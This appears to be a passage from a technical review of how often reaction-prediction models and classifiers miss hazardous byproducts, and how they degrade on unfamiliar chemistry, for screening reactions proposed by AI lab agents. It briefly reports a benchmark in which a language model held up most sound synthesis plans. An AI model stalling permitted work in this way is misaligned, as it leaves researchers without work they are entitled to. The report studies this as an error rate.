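Kim and colleagues searched about 3.8 million patent reactions and 49 million from Reaxys for toxic products. They took their list of toxins from the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory for 2018, which contains 694 chemicals that harm health or the environment. Software converted 482 of the names into SMILES, and the group kept 17 chemicals that appeared as products in enough records. The stated cut-off was 100 records, but the paper's table shows only 43 for butyl acrylate and 91 for ethylene oxide. Five of the 17 are gases at room temperature (ammonia, hydrogen chloride, formaldehyde, propene and ethylene oxide), and the rest are liquids or solids such as styrene, phenol and sulfuric acid.

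Individual explosives appeared in too few reactions for a model to learn from, so the researchers looked for parts of molecules that can make a compound explosive. University safety guides listed 22 of these, and the researchers kept the eight with the most records. The eight include azides, peroxides and nitroso groups, but also carbon–carbon double and triple bonds. Forming a carbon–carbon double bond is weak evidence of danger, since vegetable oil contains them too.

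A positive example was a reaction with the hazard among its products but not among its reactants. The group removed duplicates, reactions with more than ten reactants and reactions whose elements did not match on the two sides. For negative examples, they took patent reactions that did not list the hazard on either side and discarded those that were too easy because the reactants contained none of the hazard's elements. They then kept the 10,000 with the highest yields, reasoning that these were less likely to have formed a hazardous byproduct. A random 10% of the reactions went into the test set, another 10% into a validation set and the rest into training.

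### The error rates

The group counted a hazard as caught if it appeared among the predictor's predictions. Besides the Molecular Transformer, they tested a graph network. It represents molecules as atoms joined by bonds, identifies the bonds most likely to change and ranks the possible products. They also tried three kinds of classifier, each of which represented the reactants differently.

| Model | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
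|---|---|---|
| Molecular Transformer, as published | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| Molecular Transformer, retrained on the hazard data | 65.6% | 2.5% |
| Graph network, first prediction | 80.5% | 1.1% |
| Graph network, first 10 predictions | 62.2% | 3.4% |
| Graph network, first 100 predictions | 47.2% | 8.7% |
| Classifier using SMILES strings | 21.3% | 1.5% |
| Classifier using molecular graphs | 16.8% | 2.8% |
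| Classifier using lists of fragments | 9.3% | 2.1% |

The abstract compares the 9% with a range of 47% to 66% for existing predictors, but that range excludes the two worst results. Even with 100 predictions for each reaction, the graph network missed nearly half of the hazards.

Overall accuracy did not reflect these failures. The published Molecular Transformer was right in 89.9% of cases, mainly because most of the test reactions were harmless and it rarely predicted a hazard. Counting 100 of the graph network's predictions instead of one lowered its accuracy from 90.2% to 88.5%, but also reduced the share of hazards it missed from 81% to 47%. A laboratory that chose between those two settings by accuracy would pick the one that misses more hazards.

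A model missed 83% of recorded hazards despite 88.6% accuracy on a patent benchmark. One likely reason is that it predicts only the main product, and a small molecule such as ammonia is often the second product in a record. The hazard data also included Reaxys reactions, which may differ from the patents the model was trained on.

Another reason for the misses is that some predictions were not valid molecules. In their supplement, Kim and colleagues show that the Molecular Transformer's false-negative rate rose and fell with its share of invalid SMILES strings, and that both were higher for larger molecules. Retraining made performance worse on large molecules and explosive substructures because the retrained model produced more invalid strings. A laboratory could catch some of these misses by having a chemist review any reaction with an invalid prediction instead of passing it as safe.

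The retrained model and the classifiers had the same training data, so the group concluded that yes-or-no classifiers are better suited to finding hazards. The gap between 66% and 9% supports this, but the invalid strings weaken the comparison, because a more successful retraining might have narrowed the gap.

### How the best classifier works

Each hazard has its own classifier. Before training, software cuts the reactants in the training data into overlapping fragments, each centred on one atom and reaching up to two bonds away. It then makes a library of the fragments that occur at least five times. The library for ammonia has 6,472 fragments, so each reactant becomes a row of 6,472 ones and zeros that record which fragments it contains. A reaction becomes a table of up to ten rows.

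The network condenses each row to 128 numbers, using the same settings for every reactant. For each of the 128 positions, it keeps only the largest value from any reactant, so the order of the reactants makes no difference. Further layers turn the result into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(g(max(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀))))

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the rows, f condenses a row to 128 numbers, g combines the 128 largest values into one number, and σ converts that number to a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the hazard will form. Lowering this threshold would catch more hazards but also flag more harmless reactions, and a laboratory would probably accept those extra false alarms for something as toxic as hydrogen cyanide.

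The classifier's inputs contain no amounts, temperatures or order of addition, so it would give the same answer for a cooled azide reaction and an overheated one. Joung, Casetti and colleagues (2026) note in *An overview of reaction outcome prediction with physics-based and data-driven methods* that current models often leave out temperature, concentration and time. The library also lacks rare fragments, so the classifier could overlook the unusual part of a new reagent.

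### Did it learn chemistry?

Kim and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what drove the predictions. This method works backwards through the network one layer at a time, dividing the final score among the inputs while keeping the total constant. Each fragment of each reactant receives a share of the score.

Many of the results made chemical sense. For 14 of the 17 toxins, the fragment with the largest share was usually a piece of the toxin itself, such as the benzene ring in phenol. Among other fragments, the phenol classifier most often gave weight to a benzene ring bonded to an oxygen atom that was attached to another group. Breaking the bond between the oxygen and that group can produce phenol. The ammonia classifier gave more weight to fragments found in urea, a well-known source of ammonia.

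The ammonia classifier also gave weight to double-bonded oxygen, which occurred in 1,222 positive training reactions and 5,754 negative ones. Relying on that fragment alone would have produced thousands of false alarms. The classifier correctly classified 96% of the negative reactions, so it must have combined the fragment with other information.

Other results suggest that the classifiers partly learned which fragments are common in the data. For nitroso groups, the fragment with the second-largest influence was tetrafluoroborate, an ion of boron and fluorine. It occurred in 86 of the positive reactions, about 29%, and in only five negative ones. There could be a chemical reason, since chemists sometimes add nitroso groups with a tetrafluoroborate salt. But the ion itself contains no nitrogen, so the classifier might raise a false alarm about an unrelated tetrafluoroborate salt. The group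 could not tell from the model whether it had learned a chemical relationship or a coincidence in the data.

For azides and triple bonds, the classifier was largely detecting hazards already present in the ingredients. About 98% of the reactions that formed the azide substructure used sodium azide, so a simple check for sodium azide would have caught nearly all of them. Of the reactions that counted as forming a carbon–carbon triple bond, 96% started with a molecule that already had one and only replaced a hydrogen atom at the end of that bond.

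The group then checked how often the most influential fragment was at least five times as common in the positive data as in the negative data. This was true of only about 1% of the toxin predictions, but the group concluded that such imbalance may have biased the predictions for six of the eight explosive substructures. The 9% figure averages over toxins and explosive substructures, so part of it reflects tasks that a list of reagents could have handled.

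### What the test could not measure

The Toxics Release Inventory does not list hydrogen or carbon monoxide. It lists hydrogen cyanide, so presumably too few records included it as a product, which would be consistent with the case of DIC and Oxyma.

A reaction also counted as hazardous only if someone had recorded the hazardous product. For example, making an acid chloride with oxalyl chloride gives off hydrogen chloride, which the record normally omits. The test could therefore include such a reaction as a negative example for hydrogen chloride and count a correct prediction of the gas as a false alarm. Worse, training on such examples would teach the classifier not to predict the gas.

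Choosing high-yield reactions does not solve this problem, because the intended reaction's byproducts increase with its yield. A perfect yield of the acid chloride therefore produces the most gas. A high yield does make side products less likely, since it leaves less material for competing reactions.

Many of the reactions that AI agents propose are also not high-yield. Low-yield reactions, such as the Chan–Lam couplings that GPT-5.4 tried to improve, leave more unused material and probably form more side products, so the false-positive rate from the 2021 test may not apply to them.

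The random split probably made the test easier too. Vogel and colleagues explain that it can put reactions that make the same change to slightly different molecules in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then do well by recognising a familiar reaction, which would not help it with a new one.

Some results rest on very few reactions. Butyl acrylate had 43 positive examples, so only about four would have been in the test set. A classifier that missed half of all such reactions would have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four. False-negative rates also tended to fall as the number of positive examples grew, so the classifiers are likely to miss hazards with few records more often than average.

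### From error rates to numbers of reactions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 reactions and 1% of them are hazardous. That makes 100 hazardous reactions and 9,900 harmless ones. If the best classifier's average rates applied to a single check for all hazards, it would miss about 9 hazardous reactions and catch 91:

100 × 0.093 ≈ 9

It would also flag about 208 harmless reactions:

9,900 × 0.021 ≈ 208

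The same calculation for two of the predictors gives very different results:

| Model | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Transformer, as published | 17 | 83 | 30 |
| Graph network, first 100 predictions | 53 | 47 | 861 |
| Classifier using lists of fragments | 91 | 9 | 208 |

About 30% of the classifier's 299 alarms would be real, and a chemist could plausibly review all of them. Of the roughly 9,700 reactions that passed, about 1 in 1,000 would be hazardous, compared with 1 in 100 before screening. That is a large improvement, but nine hazardous reactions would still reach the robot.

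These results depend heavily on how common hazardous reactions are. If only 0.1% of the proposals were hazardous, the classifier would catch nine of the ten hazardous reactions but raise about 210 false alarms. Only 4% of its alarms would be real, and reviewers may stop reading them carefully. If 10% were hazardous, 83% of the alarms would be real, but the classifier would miss 93 hazardous reactions.

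A real check would also need more than one classifier. The group trained 25, one for each hazard. If each wrongly flags 2.1% of harmless reactions and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is:

1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁵ ≈ 0.41

If the classifiers' errors were independent, the full set would flag about 41% of harmless reactions, or roughly 4,100 of the 9,900. The errors are probably not independent, because the classifiers work in the same way and share much of their negative data. The share flagged would be 2.1% if they all made the same mistakes and 52.5% if their mistakes never overlapped. Kim and colleagues did not report a combined figure.

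To bring the combined rate down to 5%, each classifier would have to flag only about 0.2% of harmless reactions, a tenth of the current rate. Raising the thresholds could achieve this, but the classifiers would then miss more hazards. Another option is to run only the classifiers for hazards that the laboratory cannot contain. For example, a laboratory that runs its reactions in a well-ventilated enclosure may not need a warning about traces of styrene.

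Errors tend to cluster in particular types of reaction, so an average miss rate of 9% doesn't mean that each hazardous reaction has a 9% chance of being missed. When Vogel and colleagues tested their equation-completing model, it made no errors on 513 of 635 reaction templates, while 28 templates accounted for half of its errors. If hazard classifiers behave similarly, they could pass every mistake made by an agent that favours one of the difficult types, and running the same check twice would not help.

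### Later measurements

Little work of the same kind has appeared since 2021, and there still seems to be no published false-negative rate for hydrogen, carbon monoxide or hydrogen cyanide. *Predicting Chemical Reaction Outcomes Based on Electron Movements Using Machine Learning* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2025) has the same senior author as the KAIST study. It presents byproducts as one motive for its model, Reactron, but reports accuracy only for products and mechanisms. The training data also exclude reactions of organometallic compounds, so the model had no examples of metal carbonyls releasing carbon monoxide.

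Some newer systems include a hazard check, but with no measurement of how many hazards it misses. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an agent that predicts a reaction's product and then looks up the product's safety. In one demonstration, the agent flagged the product, 4-chlorophenol, as toxic, while two other agent designs gave no warning. Such a check can only assess products that the predictor outputs, so if the predictor misses 83% of hazardous products, even a perfect safety lookup would miss them too.

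*From Feasible to Practical* (2026) describes a program for planning syntheses and calls estimating the toxicity of future intermediates "virtually impossible". The program instead scores the hazards of solvents and catalysts, though only about 150 of its 1,375 chemicals have a toxicity score. It also penalises toxic groups in the reactants that do not end up in the final product. This is sensible because the atoms of those groups go into byproducts, but it would miss a harmless-looking group that leaves as carbon monoxide.

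Research on impurities is closer to the problem because it deals with unwanted products. *AI-assisted chemical reaction impurity prediction and propagation* describes a tool that tracks impurities from one step of a synthesis to the next, and demonstrates it on paracetamol. *ASKCOS* also has an impurity module. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *OPRD-Imp* that nobody could properly benchmark such tools because there was no suitable public data.

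This second group, which shares no members with the KAIST team, compiled a list of 784 impurities that chemists had observed in 229 reactions. The group drew the list from 62 papers in a journal on scaling up drug manufacture and checked each paper at least three times. Side reactions in the step itself produced 341 of the impurities. Another 149 came from impure starting materials, either unchanged or after reacting further. A model given only the intended ingredients would probably miss these 149.

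Software could not assign a named reaction class to 58% of the impurities from side reactions, compared with 19% of the main products. The software's limited catalogue explains part of this, since many of the reactions were ordinary ones that had gone too far. Still, a hazard check based only on the name of the planned reaction would miss much of what happens in the vial.

*OPRD-Imp* could show how many known impurities a model misses, although the paper has not yet tested a model on its data. It cannot provide a false-positive rate. The dataset includes 28 reactions with no reported impurities, but nine were intermediate steps that nobody had analysed separately, and for the other 19, chemists may have removed the impurities before analysis or failed to detect them. The paper therefore advises against treating any of the 28 as free of impurities. Gases are also likely to be scarce in the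 dataset, because a gas that escapes does not contaminate the product.

*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in language models on a related task, deciding whether a synthesis plan is ready to run. The researchers wrote three versions of the laboratory's records for each of 34 published procedures. One supported the plan, one lacked a necessary fact and one contradicted the plan. In one case, the plan called for a fixed volume of a reagent solution, and the records gave the correct concentration, no concentration or one that was too low.

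OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, approved only 4 of 64 plans that it should have stopped, but it also held up 27 of 32 sound plans. With the group's review procedure, which requires the model to link each requirement to a record, it approved 6 of the 64 but still held up 20 of the 32. The cases concerned matters such as reagent amounts, vessel ratings and cooling, so they do not show whether a language model would detect an unexpected gas.

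To be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than 1% of reactions that produce hazardous gases, a laboratory would have to try it on about 300 such reactions without a miss. If 1% of an agent's proposals are hazardous, finding 300 by random sampling would mean running about 30,000 reactions and measuring the gas from each. Running them would take two and a half weeks at the rate Molecule.one gives for its laboratory. Collecting 300 known hazardous reactions from the literature would be quicker, but the test would then leave out reactions that nobody has yet recognised as hazardous, such as the one between DIC and Oxyma before 2019.

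## How much less accurate are the models on unusual chemistry?

Reaction-prediction models lose accuracy on chemistry unlike their training data, but the loss varies widely. In *Challenging Reaction Prediction Models to Generalize to Novel Chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) withheld whole classes of reactions from a model's training. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for one class and by 75 for another.

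Developers usually shuffle a large collection of reactions, train on most of it and test on the rest. This is in-distribution testing, because the test reactions come from the same source as the training reactions. The Molecular Transformer's 88.6% and the 94.2% that *RxnNano* (2026) reports both come from in-distribution tests that used the same 480,000 patent reactions. Out-of-distribution testing uses reactions chosen to differ from the training data, such as reactions from a later date or a different class.

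An agent that looks for new reactions works out of distribution, because a reaction that nobody has run cannot be in the training data. Some automated systems deliberately choose unfamiliar reactions. The system in *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data* ran 550 reactions, each time choosing the combination whose outcome would most change its predictions for the rest. In *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise prioritized the reactions their model was least certain about. This is an efficient way to learn, but it also steers the robot towards reactions whose products are hardest to predict.

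### New patents, new authors and later years

Bradshaw and colleagues used Pistachio, a commercial collection of reactions from patents. After cleaning, it held about 2.8 million different reactions. They trained a model very similar to the Molecular Transformer on 1 million of them and tested it on three sets of 100,000:

| Test reactions | First answer correct | Correct answer in first five |
|---|---|---|
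| Random selection | 65% | 77% |
| From patents not used in training | 58% | 70% |
| From authors not used in training | 55% | 67% |

The random selection is easier because a patent often describes many closely related reactions, and shuffling puts some in the training set and others in the test set. An agent's reaction is unlikely to come from a patent in the training data, so the two lower rows better indicate everyday accuracy, even for well-known chemistry.

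All three figures are well below 88.6%, mainly because the Pistachio test is harder. The same kind of model scored 87.1% on the usual patent benchmark. Bradshaw and colleagues also say they did not try to build the most accurate model possible. The exact percentages changed when they varied the model and the data, but the pattern stayed much the same.

They then trained a series of models, each on about 250,000 reactions recorded up to a certain year. Accuracy fell on reactions recorded after the cutoff, and fell further as the gap grew. The model with a 1996 cutoff still predicted some reactions from nearly 25 years later, probably because reactions such as the Suzuki coupling have stayed popular.

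The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction shows what happens when a new reaction comes into use. It joins a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring with the help of a palladium catalyst, and chemists first reported it in 1994. Patents took longer to include it, so the model with the 1996 cutoff had seen only one example. The group tested all the models on the same set of about 16,000 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions:

| Last year of training data | Buchwald–Hartwig examples in training | First answer correct |
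|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 5.2% |
| 2000 | 26 | 15% |
| 2004 | 126 | 24% |
| 2010 | 520 | 39% |
| 2014 | 1,071 | 49% |
| 2018 | 1,684 | 64% |
| 2020 | 1,750 | 62% |

The number of examples may not explain the whole improvement, because later patents also contain more of the molecules chemists now like to use. Still, the model needed well over a thousand examples to get most of these reactions right. Newly discovered hazards usually appear in only a handful of papers at first, so adding the few reports about DIC and Oxyma to the training data would probably not teach a model of this kind to predict hydrogen cyanide.

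### Reaction classes missing from the training data

To test the models on unfamiliar chemistry more directly, Bradshaw and colleagues removed one reaction class at a time from the training data. Some classes are hard to predict even with examples, so for each class the team also trained a comparison model on data that included 1,000 reactions of that class.

| Class | First answer correct, with 1,000 examples | First answer correct, with none | Correct answer in first five, with none |
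|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki couplings of triflates | 85% | 83% | 94% |
| Suzuki couplings of chlorides | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| All Suzuki couplings | 76% | 51% | 72% |
| Grignard reactions with esters | 85% | 10% | 28% |
| Heck reactions | 63% | 7% | 40% |

A Suzuki coupling joins two carbon atoms, one of which starts out attached to boron and the other to a group that leaves. In the first two rows, the researchers withheld only the couplings in which that group is a triflate or a chlorine atom. The model lost less than 10 points because it could learn the same change from the remaining Suzuki couplings. Withholding all Suzuki couplings lowered accuracy much more, but the model still got about half right, perhaps because the training data included similar reactions that use magnesium, zinc or tin in place of boron.

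The Grignard result has a different cause. A Grignard reagent is a carbon compound of magnesium, and its carbon atom attacks the carbon of a carbon–oxygen double bond. In most of the Grignard reactions left in the training data, the reagent adds once. With an ester, the first attack usually produces a ketone that is more reactive than the ester, so a second molecule of the reagent attacks the ketone. The comparison model scored 91.1% on these double additions, while the model without examples scored 4.5%. Both models scored about 55% on single additions.

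The researchers then fed the model's first prediction back in as a reactant and ran the model again. Accuracy on the double additions rose from 4.5% to 49.7%. The model could often predict each addition but had not learned that the reaction continues after the first. A hazard check could do the same by running the model again on the predicted product and the remaining reagents. Each extra round can introduce errors, but a single round may stop before the step that releases a gas.

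Heck reactions join an aromatic ring to a carbon–carbon double bond and can produce several isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. In many of its errors, the model predicted the wrong isomer. When the researchers ignored the three-dimensional arrangement around the double bond, the model's accuracy without examples rose from 7% to 17%, and the comparison model's rose from 63% to 85%. When they also accepted products joined at a different position, these figures rose to 42% and 89%. Choosing between isomers therefore explains much of the difficulty, but without examples the model still got more than half of the reactions wrong under this looser scoring.

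Real discovery could be harder than these tests. A model trained without Suzuki couplings can still learn from similar reactions that chemists invented after the Suzuki coupling. The researchers also left out about a quarter of the collection because their classification software did not recognise those reactions, which may include some of the strangest chemistry.

### Similar losses in other models

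Other kinds of model show comparable drops. Chen and colleagues tested Reactron, which predicts the movement of electrons, on reactions whose templates were absent from its training data. It predicted the products correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% on the full test set. Cao, Luo and Coley (2026) report results for a newer electron-tracking model in *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer*. It chose the correct next step 56.9% of the time on 12 withheld reaction types, and 80.1% after training on 32 examples of each.

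Models that score about the same on a standard benchmark can differ in how well they handle unusual chemistry. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) compared four models that each included the recorded product in their first ten answers about 90% of the time on an ordinary test. When the researchers withheld nearly all ester-forming reactions from training, one model had a clear advantage. They suggest that it had learned similar intermediate stages from other reactions, such as amide couplings. In *DeepMech* (2025), two standard models failed completely on withheld reactions of anhydrides, while the paper's own model did moderately well. The paper acknowledges that its test reactions shared some elementary steps with the training data, and that a stricter test would use steps the model had never seen.

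Models can be less accurate on unfamiliar molecules even when the reaction is familiar. In an early benchmark, *Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models* (2023), Sabanza Gil, Bran and colleagues found that the Molecular Transformer's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on unusually heavy products, although a molecule's weight has little to do with how it reacts. More recently, *Expediting hit-to-lead progression in drug discovery through reaction prediction and multi-dimensional optimization* tested yield predictions for a single reaction class, the Minisci reaction. The average error was 6.7 percentage points for new combinations of known ingredients and 12.6 points when both ingredients were new.

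Conversational language models can also be less accurate on unusual chemistry. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backwards from a product to its reactants, and its accuracy dropped from about 83% for known reactions to 25% for unknown ones. Google has released stronger models since, and working backwards is a different task from predicting products, so this result is only indirect evidence about the agents of 2026.

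### Can software warn that a prediction is unreliable?

A large loss of accuracy would matter less if software could flag the predictions most likely to be wrong for a chemist to review. Researchers have tried three warning signs: low model confidence, a large distance between the reaction and the training data, and disagreement between models.

The Molecular Transformer's confidence score ranks a correct prediction above an incorrect one about 89% of the time, but only in-distribution reactions were tested. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly and checking how much its answers vary can provide a similar signal. In *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), this variation separated right from wrong answers well for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the test used only 100 randomly chosen reactions, and both models were poor at predicting products.

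Neves and colleagues tested a confidence score on new molecules in a real laboratory. Their model doesn't predict products. It predicts whether a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction will reach a yield of more than 10%. On recorded reactions unlike the training data, its high-confidence predictions looked excellent, with a successful reaction ranking above a failed one more than 90% of the time. The researchers then used the model to choose reactions between ingredients that were absent from all its training data:

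| Reactions tested | Share that worked |
|---|---|
| Baseline set, chosen partly for diversity and uncertainty | about 19% |
| Moderate confidence (below 0.85) | 21% |
| High confidence (above 0.85) | 33% |

The score was useful because high-confidence reactions worked more often than the others. But two-thirds of the high-confidence reactions failed, whereas at least 85% should have worked if the score were a true probability. The same model did much better on 11 pairs of ingredients that had failed in earlier experiments. It recommended four sets of conditions for each pair, and 27 of the 44 reactions worked, with at least one success for 10 of the 11 pairs. These pairs came from the published and in-house experiments that the project drew on, so they were probably more familiar to the model.

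Vogel and colleagues found that their equation-completing model often assigned high confidence to answers that balanced but were wrong. A hazard check that relied on confidence could therefore miss these errors, and an atom count would not reveal them.

Distance from the training data doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. Software first converts each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which fragments it contains. Bradshaw and colleagues calculated a fingerprint for each reaction by subtraction:

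reaction fingerprint = fingerprint of products − fingerprint of reactants

Fragments that stay the same cancel out, so the result describes what the reaction changes. The distance between two fingerprints, a and b, is:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The distance is 0 when two reactions change the same fragments in the same proportions. For each test reaction, the researchers averaged the distances to the five nearest training reactions. Larger distances were more common in the hardest classes, which were the Heck reactions, the Grignard reactions with esters and the full set of Suzuki couplings. The researchers compared whole classes, so the result doesn't show how well distance would identify individual errors.

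Vogel and colleagues provide some evidence from individual reactions that their model did worse on unusual chemistry. The model balanced 68.5% of uncurated patent reactions whose similarity to the benchmark data was at least 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 39% of those with a similarity below 0.20. The reactions also differed in other ways, and a balanced equation may still be wrong.

Distance measures have weaknesses that matter for gases. Bradshaw and colleagues left reagents out of their fingerprints because common solvents and catalysts would have dominated the comparison. That is sensible for comparing reaction classes, but it means a new oxidant or coupling reagent would not make a reaction look unusual, even if it were the source of a toxic gas. Comparing only the ingredients can also miss unfamiliar reactions between ordinary ingredients, since the withheld classes were less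 unusual in their reactants than in how those reactants changed.

Using a reaction fingerprint is also somewhat circular, because it requires the product, which the model has to predict. If the model wrongly predicts a familiar product, the reaction will seem familiar too.

Showing a chemist the nearest training reactions, instead of just a number, can make distance more useful. *Mapping the Space of Chemical Reactions Using Attention-Based Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search of this kind over 2.4 million reactions. For eight of ten reactions from a class withheld from training, the nearest match in the original training data belonged to a closely related class. A chemist could then judge whether the match is relevant and look up what that reaction gives off.

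The remaining approach is to compare several predictions. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes ensembles, in which researchers train several models and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of models. A bigger drawback for hazard prediction is that models trained on the same records can all leave out the same gas.

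Agreement between methods that work differently is stronger evidence, although Vogel and colleagues' model and SynRBL agreed on only a minority of the hardest benchmark reactions. High confidence did not make agreement more likely on uncurated patent data, where the two methods agreed on 70% of the reactions that both could balance and on 66% of those for which both also gave high confidence scores. Nobody knows the correct answers for these reactions, but in many of the high-confidence disagreements at least one equation must have been wrong, unless both were acceptable.

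### What the losses imply for hazardous byproducts

No one seems to have published how often models miss hazardous byproducts in reaction classes absent from their training data. Tests of unfamiliar chemistry mostly score the major product. Bradshaw and colleagues even removed reactions whose only new product had fewer than two non-hydrogen atoms, which would exclude any that listed only hydrogen, ammonia or hydrogen chloride.

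Accuracy can fall less for byproducts than for major products. Software can find the leftover atoms by subtracting the predicted product from the reactants. Isomers have the same formula, so the result is still right if the model predicts the wrong isomer of a Heck product. For the withheld Heck reactions, this subtraction would be right at least 42% of the time, even though the model named the exact product in only 7% of cases. With examples in training, the corresponding figure was 89%.

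The prediction of the major product seems to be the weaker link. Given the correct major product, Vogel and colleagues' model completed 91.7% of the equations in its hardest benchmark test. But if a predictor gets only 51% of the major products right, as with the withheld Suzuki couplings, and the errors are independent, both steps will be right for about 47% of reactions:

0.51 × 0.917 ≈ 0.47

This mixes results from different datasets, so it is only a rough guide. For familiar reactions, the same kind of estimate gave 88%.

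Classifiers that predict hazards directly don't need to predict a major product. The best ones missed 9% of recorded hazards in a random split, and their miss rate on new reaction classes is probably higher. They might do reasonably well when a new reaction releases gas through a familiar bond change, much as the Suzuki model learned from related couplings. They are more likely to fail when the gas comes from a new reagent or from two known reagents that nobody has recorded reacting together.

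Even a few unfamiliar reactions could account for most of the misses. Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 hazardous reactions are familiar and that the classifiers miss 9% of them, or about 7. If they missed half of the other 20, that would add 10 more. The 50% is assumed for illustration, but the example shows why a laboratory should not apply an average miss rate to an agent that favours new chemistry.

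Researchers could measure the real figure with existing data. They could take the patent reactions that list a hazardous product, withhold one reaction class at a time, retrain the classifiers and count the hazards they miss in that class. For gases that the records often omit, researchers would still have to run unfamiliar reactions and measure what they give off.

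## Can models that track every atom predict the byproducts?

Models that track every atom can predict many byproducts of familiar reactions, including some gases, but nobody seems to have published how often they miss a hazardous one. They predict a reaction's mechanism, the sequence of elementary steps (single events of bond making or breaking) that leads from the reactants to the products. *DeepMech* illustrates this with the reaction of acetyl chloride and isopropylamine, which forms an amide:

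CH₃COCl + (CH₃)₂CHNH₂ → CH₃CONHCH(CH₃)₂ + HCl

A standard predictor outputs only the amide. A mechanistic model first predicts that the amine's nitrogen bonds to the carbon that holds the chlorine. It applies that change to the mixture and uses the result as the input for its next prediction, in which the chloride leaves. In the third step, the nitrogen loses a proton. The process ends when the model predicts no further change. Because no step deletes the chloride or the proton, both remain in the mixture, where they form hydrogen chloride, a corrosive gas. The model also predicts the intermediates, so this method could in principle flag a toxic one such as hydrazoic acid.

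### The first large collection of mechanisms

Patent records do not include mechanisms, so Joung, Fong and colleagues (2024) had to add them for *Beyond Major Product Prediction*. They wrote templates for the elementary steps of the 86 most common reaction classes in Pistachio, the commercial patent collection. Software applied the templates to each record's reactants until it reached the recorded product, then discarded the pathways that did not lead to that product. This worked for about 70% of the reactions. Some of the others failed because the record left out an ingredient, such as the water or hydroxide that splits an ester. The final dataset had about 1.3 million reactions and 5.8 million steps.

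The templates restore many of the byproducts that the records omit. One model trained on the data predicted triphenylphosphine oxide from a Wittig reaction and boric acid from a Suzuki coupling. It also predicted an alkyl chloride impurity, which can form when leftover chloride attacks a newly made sulfonate ester. The 86 classes include the removal of Boc groups, so the data should contain many examples of carbon dioxide leaving a molecule.

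The models tracked only the heavier atoms, because the templates let a molecule gain or lose a proton without recording where it came from or went. A model of this kind could remove a proton from an alcohol in the presence of a hydride and never account for the hydrogen gas produced.

Two of the three models wrote their answers as SMILES strings, with nothing to stop them from adding or losing atoms. In one prediction, a text-based model correctly removed a chloride ion but also deleted part of the molecule it was building. Adding atoms sometimes improved the score, even though it was also an error. Some patent records of Suzuki couplings omit the palladium catalyst, and the text-based models sometimes added a palladium atom and used it to reach the recorded product. One of them got 40% of the couplings with iodine compounds right, while the third model, which edits the bonds between existing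 atoms, got none right.

Joung and colleagues argue that predicting these couplings without palladium is not necessarily a good result. For a safety check, the model that failed to predict them is more useful, because its failure suggests that the ingredient list is incomplete.

On 14 reaction classes absent from the training data, the 2024 models were generally less accurate than versions of the same models that predicted the product in one go. The group's explanations included missing reagents, a narrow range of training reactions and errors that build up over several steps.

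### How FlowER keeps count of the electrons

A year later, *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2025) presented FlowER, which moves electrons among a fixed set of atoms. FlowER represents a mixture as a bond-electron matrix, a table with one row and one column for each atom. Each diagonal cell holds the number of unshared electrons on one atom, and each other cell holds the number of bonds between two atoms. Every bond appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal, which matches its two electrons, so the cells add up to the number of outer electrons in the mixture.

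Suppose a hydride ion, a hydrogen atom with two unshared electrons, meets the O–H bond of an alcohol. The rest of the alcohol does not change, so the table needs only three atoms:

| | Hydride H | Alcohol H | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydride H** | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| **Alcohol H** | 0 → 1 | 0 | 1 → 0 |
| **O** | 0 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 6 |

The hydride's two electrons become a bond between the two hydrogen atoms, which makes hydrogen gas. The two electrons from the old O–H bond stay on the oxygen. There are eight electrons before and after, so the changes add up to zero:

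−2 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0

FlowER predicts only the changes in where electrons sit, and its design forces those changes to sum to zero. Each atom has its own row, and the model cannot add or remove rows, so no atom can appear or vanish. This includes hydrogen atoms, so hydrogen gas cannot be left out of the answer as it can from a SMILES string. A balanced answer can still be wrong if the model puts the electrons in the wrong places.

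The model learns these changes by a technique called flow matching. During training, software blends the table for the reactants, x₀, with the table for the products, x₁:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁

Here t runs from 0 (reactants) to 1 (products). Halfway through the hydride example, the hydride has one unshared electron and half a bond to the other hydrogen. The network learns the direction of change, x₁ − x₀, from intermediate points like this one, which are not real chemical states. To predict a new step, the program starts with the reactants' table and moves it a little in the direction the network gives, repeating until t reaches 1. It then rounds the fractions to whole electrons without changing the total.

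### Why repeated runs give different products

The program adds a little random noise to the reactants' table before each run, so it can predict different products for the same mixture. Joung and colleagues ran each prediction many times, often 16 or 32, and ranked the outcomes by how often they appeared.

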